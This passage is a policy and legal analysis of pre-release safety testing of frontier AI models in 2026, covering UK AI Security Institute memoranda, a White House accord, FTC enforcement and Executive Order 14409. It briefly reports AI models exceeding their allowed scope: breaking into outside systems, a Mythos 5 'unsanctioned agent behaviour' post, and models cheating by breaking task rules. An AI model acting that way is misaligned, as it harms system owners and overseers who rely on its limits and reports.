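DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) goes furthest, with the company providing the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". But the text doesn't define "priority", give a number of days, or specify that access comes before launch.

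| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Company's part in security work | Continue joint research | Possibly share more technical information | Priority access to models; more exchange of technical information |
| Government's part in security work | Continue joint research and help reduce risks | Work with the company to understand and reduce risks | Joint research on safety and security |
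| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Legal force | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding |
| Confidentiality | No terms | No terms | Data protection law only |
| Publication of test results | No terms | No terms | No terms |

English courts respect a statement that a document is not binding, even between businesses. In a 1920s case about tissue paper, the House of Lords held that a detailed trading arrangement was not a contract because the companies had stated in it that it was not a legal agreement. If Google stopped giving access, the government could not sue on the memorandum.

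All three memoranda are also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so the parties can have contracts alongside them. A contract would naturally cover who may handle a model and whether the developer can review a report before publication. Even without a contract, English law protects secrets that a company hands over in obvious confidence. According to the Mint column, the institute's staff are under strict non-disclosure agreements.

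Google DeepMind has a second memorandum with the institute, on research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says it covers shared access to the company's models and data, and joint publications. Joint papers on how to monitor a model's reasoning are useful, but agreeing to write them does not commit either party to publishing the results of safety tests.

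The government's other interests in these companies are a fair reason for concern. In the same memorandum that promises priority access, Google and DSIT agree to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer. It states that taking part will neither help nor hurt Google in competitions for public contracts. This addresses favouritism in purchasing, but it does less to address the risk that a department seeking investment from a developer might hesitate to publish a damaging result about the developer's model.

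### Whether developers gave access

Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, believed the Bletchley summit had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models for testing. In its May 2024 report, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some had not done so. It wanted the next government to name any developer that refused and to publish the developer's reasons.

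Access was much better by 2026. The institute tested Mythos in April. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model came out, in late summer. Most of this evidence comes from ministers and officials, who have an interest in showing that the voluntary approach works, but the institute's published results on Mythos support their account.

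Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quoted a letter to MPs in which De Zoete confirmed that the institute had been left out. Anthropic said this was because only a set of US organisations had the model.

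Later that month, the press reported that Washington had asked American developers to withhold new models from the British. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office. A US official said the government wanted to test the models and secure American systems before partners got access. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

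The request may explain Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic did not say so, and the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra at around the same time. US testers may have already finished with Astra by then.

Britain imposed no penalty on Anthropic, and its spokesperson said the two were still collaborating closely. Participation in the British programme therefore seems to be voluntary in practice. The pressure in this episode was to stay out of the programme, and it came from a different government.

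By October the institute had access again. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quoted Narayan as saying that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan didn't name all the models, and warned that a country using other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

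### What the institute publishes

The institute's first published results, in May 2024, covered models that were already public and identified them only by colour. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of testing. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system remained vulnerable, and protection varied across companies. Findings in this form are useful to a minister, but a customer can't use them to work out which company's product is weaker.

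In 2026 the institute published more about individual models, and did so quickly. It released its cyber results for Mythos within six days of Anthropic's announcement. Two days later ministers used them in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, warning that the model was substantially better at cyber offence than any the institute had assessed before. They also gave the institute's estimate that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before.

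Some of the institute's publications are unwelcome to developers. ITPro mentions a post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, and the institute has also published research on how models cheat by breaking a task's rules or exceeding its scope. A developer with a general veto over publication would presumably have tried to stop the Mythos 5 post, so its appearance is some evidence that Anthropic had no such veto or chose not to use it.

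The institute's advice to ministers can also become public. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. The institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of AI progress but warned that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

The government publishes all of this at its own discretion, though Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request a department's records. The Act exempts information that a department received in confidence, but that exemption, like the American one for business secrets, is a poor fit for the testers' own findings. To withhold the findings, officials would probably use the exemptions for commercial interests or national security, which require them to weigh the public interest in disclosure.

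### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the intention to legislate. In January 2025 the government said it would soon publish a consultation on its proposals. The government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

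The promised binding rules could have obliged developers to provide their models. The promised statutory footing would have assigned the work to the institute, which would largely have settled the problem under the 1932 understanding. But the stated aim of this second promise was to strengthen voluntary collaboration, so on its own it would have left developers free to refuse.

Six months later an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). This policy is reasonable when a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, but it does little about a model that is dangerous before anyone in Britain has bought it.

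The argument for delaying legislation is that the institute was getting most of what it wanted without it. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Narayan told MPs roughly this on 8 July 2026, saying that legislation might eventually have a place but that the institute already had early access to recent frontier models. The argument weakened within two months, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

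In the same month, Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines by its ability to overpower or get around human authorities. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to progress without government support.

In an October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that had called for statutory powers in 2024, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

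The most detailed proposal came on 18 November, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards, and noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would have the power to require independent checks and to delay or prohibit deployment. Keeping the two separate may make developers more open with the institute, since it couldn't punish them.

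Even such a law might not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had not released the model in Britain, so a duty triggered by a British release would not have applied. If a broader duty had applied and the US government had turned its request into an order, Anthropic would have had to disobey one of the two governments. American companies build most of the leading models, and the other party to the Google DeepMind memorandum is formally an American company too, Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

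By early December 2026 the government had still not introduced its promised bill. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that developers should be transparent about risks, report incidents and let independent experts assess how they manage those risks. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he hopes to secure an international agreement on AI safety at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

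## White House pledges of 2023 and the accord of September 2026

The White House has twice obtained safety promises from AI companies. Neither set of promises involves government testing. The companies announce what they intend to do, then check it themselves or choose an outsider to check it.

### The pledges of 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at President Biden's White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

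The companies promised that their own staff and independent experts would try to make new models misbehave before release, a practice called red-teaming. This promise covered only models more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4. The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety test results. They meant the commitments to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such rules, so by their own terms the pledges probably still stand.

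Compliance was uneven. A year after the first seven companies signed, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä found in MIT Technology Review that they were doing more red-teaming but that outsiders still had little way to hold them to account. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, for which eleven scored zero. The scores were based only on what companies had made public, so a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero. The study is therefore better evidence that the public couldn't verify the promises than that the companies broke them.

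### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026, after months of disclosures that AI models had broken into outside systems. The executives represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 pledges. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* noted that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

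The text fits on one page. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it, including four "layers of controls and audits" for each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
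2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The outside check in the 2023 pledges was red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what it can do. The 2026 accord instead has an auditor look at whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The auditor could give a good report on the controls without testing whether the model can help someone make a chemical weapon. The accord also doesn't require the audit to happen before release.

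Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation at the time.

### Why the accord creates no legal duty

Like a letter requesting access to a model, the accord changes nobody's legal rights, so the President didn't need a statute to sign it. The executives are also free to announce how they plan to run their companies.

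A company that ignores the accord breaks no obligation that a court would recognise. The accord isn't an executive order, and it would be hard to call it a contract, since the government promised nothing in return and the phrase "morally binding" suggests that nobody meant it to be legally binding.

Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies as a deputy director of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. By statute, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin pointed out that the accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement, because nobody could show that a company had breached them. Martin found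 the firmer "will" only in the promise to meet regularly and establish safety standards.

Martin's reading is a little too harsh, because the text ends with a stronger sentence. The signatories wrote that, whether or not the law comes to require the controls and audits, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". This is a statement of fact about the companies that could turn out to be false, though it is still not a contract.

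Even the promise to meet could cause legal trouble, because competitors that agree on common standards can break antitrust law, especially if the standards slow down new products. Martin thought Trump's signature could plausibly be read as a signal that federal enforcers would not take action. But only Congress can grant an exemption, and without one state attorneys general and private parties could still sue.

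### How the FTC could enforce a pledge

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and can act against a company that tells the public one thing and does another, even if the company had no obligation to say anything. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, described such action as the main way to enforce the accord in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026).

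Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* sets out the FTC's test for deception. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and if it is material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

One example is the promise of an external auditor. Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, had signed the accord, and on 1 March 2027 its website tells business customers that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, although Alder has never hired one.

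The representation on Alder's website is false. If Alder had said nothing beyond the accord, the FTC would have a harder case, because a promise is about the future. The FTC would have to argue that Alder never intended to hire an auditor, or that Alder misled people by letting the promise stand while doing nothing to keep it. The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception lists "failure to perform promised services" among its examples of deceptive practices, though a safety audit isn't quite a service that Alder sells.

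The claim is also likely to mislead, since a hospital choosing an AI supplier would reasonably conclude that somebody outside Alder had examined the controls. Hiring a consultant for two days to look at one minor control might not protect Alder, because courts have accepted that the FTC's power extends to half-truths and implied claims, according to the National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle*. A claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of consumers.

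The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, meaning that they matter to buyers. The accord would also help the FTC show materiality, because the signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which would make it harder for Alder to argue later that customers didn't care.

### Where the deception theory is weak

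The FTC would probably win against Alder, but a real signatory is unlikely to be so careless. A company with good lawyers would not mention the auditor on its sales pages. The FTC would then have only the accord to rely on, and its wording is much easier to defend. The company could call "we believe each company should" an opinion about good policy.

It could also argue that a statement signed at the White House is political speech, which the First Amendment protects far more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument when a Californian sued it about twenty-five years ago over public statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's highest court treated the statements as commercial speech. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question.

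Proving that a company broke a vague promise is also difficult. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist quoted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, complained that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose any way to measure them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The accord also has no deadline, so a company without an auditor in 2027 could say it was still looking for one.

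A company can also keep its promise without being safe. If the auditor finds that Alder's controls are terrible, Alder has still kept its promise to have an audit. The accord expects the company to fix the problems, but doesn't say how quickly or require it to stop using the model in the meantime. Alder could also publicly withdraw from the accord. It would then be hard to show that anyone was being misled, except perhaps customers who had already bought the product relying on the promise.

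The penalty for a first offence may also be small. In most deception cases the FTC obtains an order telling the company to stop, and large fines become possible only if the company violates that order. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges over broken privacy promises without paying a fine, then in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. In 2021 the Supreme Court closed one of the FTC's main routes to obtaining refunds for consumers.

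In a proposed policy statement of 1 July 2026, the FTC argued that AI companies implicitly promise accurate answers and deceive consumers if they secretly distort those answers for ideological reasons. This argument favours the FTC here, because if an implied promise counts, a signed one should be easier to enforce. But the statement is only a proposal, and it concerns what a chatbot tells its users, which is quite different from whether a board committee meets.

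### Whether the FTC would act

The FTC's investigation of AI companies predates the accord. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, notes that the agency confirmed the investigation one day after the signing and said it had begun in the summer. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), on 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands, each more than 50 pages long, covering safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

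The request for marketing materials fits a deception case, since companies make claims to customers in those materials. Brinsa cautions that the FTC hasn't said whether it is looking at deception, unfairness or both. Unfairness, which section 5 also prohibits, doesn't depend on any promise. It requires substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The incidents that became public before 29 September can't have breached the accord, because nobody had signed it yet. The 2023 pledges predate those incidents, but the FTC does not appear to have ever brought a case over them.

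Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, doubts that the investigation means much. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Khan observed that the current chair, Andrew Ferguson, has plainly said that the President alone decides what the agency will do. Khan is a political opponent of the administration, but she was citing Ferguson's own account of the agency. His account matters for the accord because the President who would decide whether to enforce it also signed it. Duball noticed that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

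The administration's general policy is mixed. In its AI Action Plan, it told the FTC to make sure that older investigations don't "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the agency has since cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. A broken safety pledge would fall into the category that the FTC still pursues.

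State attorneys general don't need the President's approval to sue, and many states have their own laws against deceptive business practices. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in October. Infobae describes that suit as concerning harm to minors, so it doesn't test whether the accord is enforceable, but a state could try using consumer protection law against a company that falsely claims to have an auditor.

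### Cato's praise and its complaint

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, liked the accord's basic design. Companies have to look for problems before anyone is hurt, and they can change their methods as the models change. They also choose their own auditors, who don't need a government licence. Cato thought the threat of FTC action gave the government enough "teeth" to punish companies that broke their word. It also expected the audits to help courts distinguish reckless developers from those that had honest accidents.

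Cato complained that the accord spells out the companies' responsibilities but not the government's. It asked who decides whether controls are "robust" and whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution. It also asked whether the government would stop at fines or would use export controls to take a company's models off the market, as it had done with Anthropic's. Cato worried that an administration could abuse such wide discretion.

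Existing law addresses part of this worry. The FTC can't simply declare a company guilty of deception and fine it, because the company can contest the charge and take the case to court. The accord gives the President no new power to punish anyone, but it doesn't remove any existing power, so a company that keeps all four promises has no assurance that the government won't act against it. Cato's praise for flexibility is also hard to reconcile with its request for clear boundaries, because defining "robust" precisely enough for companies to know whether they comply would remove much of that flexibility.

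Cato also objected that a new developer that hadn't signed the accord could ignore it, and the FTC couldn't accuse that developer of breaking a promise. Courts might come to treat the four layers as the industry's ordinary standard of care, so that a developer without them would look negligent after an accident. Cato accepted that this would take time and litigation.

### What the public can see

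Trump posted the signed accord on his social media site, Truth Social, so anyone can read the terms and see who agreed to them. The accord is therefore more open than the pre-release review framework, which the administration has not published.

It is much harder to see whether the companies are carrying out the accord. The text doesn't oblige them to name their auditors, publish the audit reports or announce who sits on the board committees. The 2023 pledges at least included public reports on new models. A company may choose to disclose more, and one that sells shares to the public may have to disclose some serious risks, but neither is the same as publishing an audit.

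The government also hadn't settled its own oversight arrangements when the accord was signed. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon choose someone to oversee the accord, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Infobae later reported that a presidential task force co-chaired by Ferguson had ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. The accord can't provide legal authority for such an order.

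The FTC can demand documents that the public can't see, including from evaluators. It plans to seek information from METR, a non-profit that investigated OpenAI's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Access to these documents could make it much easier to prove that a claim about an audit was false. It might also make companies more careful about what they let an auditor put in writing.

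## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished review framework

Under the September accord, companies arrange their own checks. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed almost four months earlier, offers them government testing before release. Section 3, on frontier models, fills less than one page of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It directed officials to write a more detailed framework within 60 days. They did so, but the White House hasn't published it, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended a briefing.

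### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 gives the work to three lead agencies: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's classified networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The three only have to consult NIST, and the order never mentions CAISI, although CAISI had held testing agreements with developers since 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* pointed out that the order spread the testing among several security organisations instead of giving CAISI the central role.

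Clause (a) directs these agencies to build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stressed that an intelligence agency therefore has the final say, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The "determination" could mean either the threshold or the finding that a particular model has crossed it. In practice the NSA director probably controls both, because nobody can apply a secret threshold without help from the people who set it.

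A developer can't run the classified benchmark on its own, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The clause also covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would fall outside it.

There is a decent argument for starting with cyber. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that cyber tests are much less contested than tests of whether a model could help build a bioweapon, because a model either exploits a real software vulnerability or it doesn't.

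Clause (b) directs the agencies to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other outside group. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners. Early access is supposed to strengthen critical infrastructure. A power company that gets the model early, for example, can find and fix security flaws in its systems before attackers have the same tool.

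The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. As Just Security noted, the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does, so in principle it could stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely.

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, plans to release its model to the public on 1 March 2027 and give trusted partners access two weeks earlier, on 15 February. If the government uses its full 30 days, Alder has to hand over the model on 16 January, 44 days before the public release. Limited releases so far have lasted about two weeks. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days before the government cleared a broad launch. Google released its Gemini 4 Carbon model to selected cybersecurity specialists on 28 October. The general release began 13 days later,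 on 10 November, according to Moon (2026) in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models.

Section 3 has no clause on what happens if the tests go badly. It doesn't let the government block a release or demand a repair, and it sets no penalty for a developer that ignores the process. It also doesn't require the government to give the developer an answer within the 30 days.

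### What changed after the May draft

In May President Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the order hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in competition with China. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable differences between that version and the signed order, both in section 3. The review period fell from 90 days to 30, and, as *Trump Drew the Right Map* explains, the signed order explicitly disclaims a mandate.

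The shorter period matters a lot to developers. Under a 90-day review, Alder would have had to hand over its model on 17 November 2026 to keep the same launch date. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, so even a 30-day review can last longer than a model stays at the top of its company's range.

The disclaimer was probably a response to Kevin Hassett, who directed the White House's National Economic Council. That spring he had floated the idea of vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", meaning that a company would need the government's approval before selling one. Neither version of the order required such approval.

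### What is known about the framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said that the framework had been ready by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports the same confirmation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft.

White House staff presented the final text to invited companies the next day. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), in the conservative Daily Signal, lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the attendees. *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites people familiar with the discussions who said Nvidia staff took part.

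Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, relying on several unnamed people whom officials had briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September adds that the White House did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so companies were essentially working from memory. The only details based on documents come from the list of records that the government refused to release in a lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a small blog, describes that list.

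| Reported feature | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| Seven pages, dated 31 July 2026 | The government's list of withheld records, as described by Bot Mutiny |
| Covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Unnamed people briefed on the text (Axios, August) |
| Open models exempt, but officials may add them later | Unnamed people familiar with the meeting (Mitchell) |
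| High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access | Unnamed people briefed on the text (Axios, August) |
| Reviewers from several parts of the administration | Unnamed people briefed on the text (Axios, August) |
| No process for reporting incidents to the public | Unnamed sources (Axios, September) |

A closed model is one whose developer does not release the weights. The reported definition doesn't quite match the order, which defines a covered model by its cyber capability alone, whether it is open or closed. The briefed companies also said that the text doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The classified threshold may define them, but one source complained in September that the government was basically telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model. In a voluntary programme a vague definition is mostly a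 nuisance, since an unsure company can ask. It would be a much bigger problem if the government punished companies that guessed wrong.

The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. This exemption seems more political than technical, because a government could test an open-weight model before release like any other, even though nobody can recall it afterwards. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed AI companies than of competition from Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the same article, said voluntary review was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models.

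It isn't clear whose employees would lose access during the review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) took the reports to mean that the developer's own staff might face restrictions. The rule might equally be meant for government employees. The order calls for protection against insider risks, and a log of who opened the model would help trace a leak. The concern about leaks is reasonable, since the Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

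Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. This improves the testing, because results from an early version might not hold for the finished product. But it also means testing would reveal a serious problem only a few weeks before launch, when the developer has the least time to fix it.

The White House chose to keep the framework secret. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the framework. The official who spoke on 3 August said that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified. Critics from both parties have called for publication. People in the industry told Semafor they worry that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer, because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

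### Which companies have taken part

The clearest confirmation comes from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model before release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports him saying that the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it".

Google has probably taken part too. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*, a Romanian news report on the October launch, says the company participates in the voluntary process for testing models with the American authorities before release. This could refer equally well to Google's May agreement with CAISI or to the new framework. The report also says that Google itself decided to limit the first release because of the risk of misuse, and that the trusted partners are members of a Google programme called Fairwind.

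Anthropic has promised to cooperate more with the US government but hasn't confirmed a review under the framework. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, its account of restoring the models that the government had forced offline in June, the company wrote that it was strengthening its work with the government on pre-release testing. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would give designated government partners expanded early access to future models. Both statements predate the framework by about a month.

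There may be more participants. CBS News reported that neither the companies nor the government has to say who took part or what the review found.

Little more had emerged by early December. On 13 October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy organisation, listed unanswered questions about the framework in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), including which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the records. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the September accord and set dates for some of its promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but that deadline is part of the accord,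 not the framework.

### Why the order may need no new law

The order begins by invoking the President's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". This is a standard formula, and no specific statute follows it. That is probably enough for most of section 3, because the section only instructs officials. The Defense Production Act was a more forceful option, but Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) noted in July that Trump, unlike Biden, had not invoked it.

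Each agency must then find authority for its own share of the work. NIST can rely on its AI mission and its power to sign agreements. CISA's founding law lets it give technical help to private organisations that ask for it. The NSA is responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive networks, and a model that can break into networks is clearly relevant to that duty. The Treasury has perhaps the weakest claim to test AI models, although it coordinates security for the banking sector. Congress created ONCD in 2021 to advise the President and coordinate cyber policy, but gave it no power over private companies.

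The strongest argument for the order's legality is that developers may refuse to take part. If agencies only asked for access, tested the model and returned a report, a legal challenge to the framework would have very little basis.

### Trusted partners and firms that never agreed

The argument from consent is weaker for trusted partners. Alder consents when it lets the NSA test its model, but if the government then helps decide that one bank gets the model on 15 February and another has to wait until March, the second bank hasn't consented to the delay.

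A lot depends on what "collaborate" means in clause (b). If the government only suggests names, Alder is choosing its own customers, as any company may. If the government has a veto, it is deciding who gets a valuable tool, and the general powers of NIST or CISA to give advice and run tests don't obviously cover that.

GPT-5.6, which came before the framework, doesn't settle the question. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said that two White House offices wanted OpenAI to restrict the model to "government-approved" partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The source's account implies that the government had a veto over partners, while OpenAI's statement could mean little more than that it sent the government a list of them.

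The order also gives no criteria for choosing partners. Just Security quoted the law firm A&O Shearman, which had noticed this immediately and urged companies to approach the agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of being chosen. Just Security saw this as the start of a patronage relationship, in which access depends on staying friendly with the administration. The Center for American Progress described an extreme hypothetical in which the government secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such a case. It would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, but the Democrats could challenge it only if they found out about it.

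Firms that make open models may also lose out because, as some of them told Fortune, customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". As far as anyone knows, the framework doesn't approve anything, but salespeople could easily give that impression.

### The "de facto licensing" argument

In the earlier article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues more fully that the administration already controls what a licensing authority would: the standards a model must meet, who can use it early, and when the public gets it. Conner contends that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. They include the export controls on Anthropic's models and the limits on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI kept in place until it got what the press called a green light.

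The argument also has support on the right. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation post from 26 June, called the programme involuntary preapproval. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

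Conner adds that this administration has a record of punishing companies it dislikes. The Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court since February over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that without published rules, nobody can tell whether such a decision was made for security reasons or because of a grudge.

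An applicant for an ordinary licence knows the standard, gets a decision with reasons, and can usually appeal. If the critics are right, developers have the burden of a licence without any of those protections.

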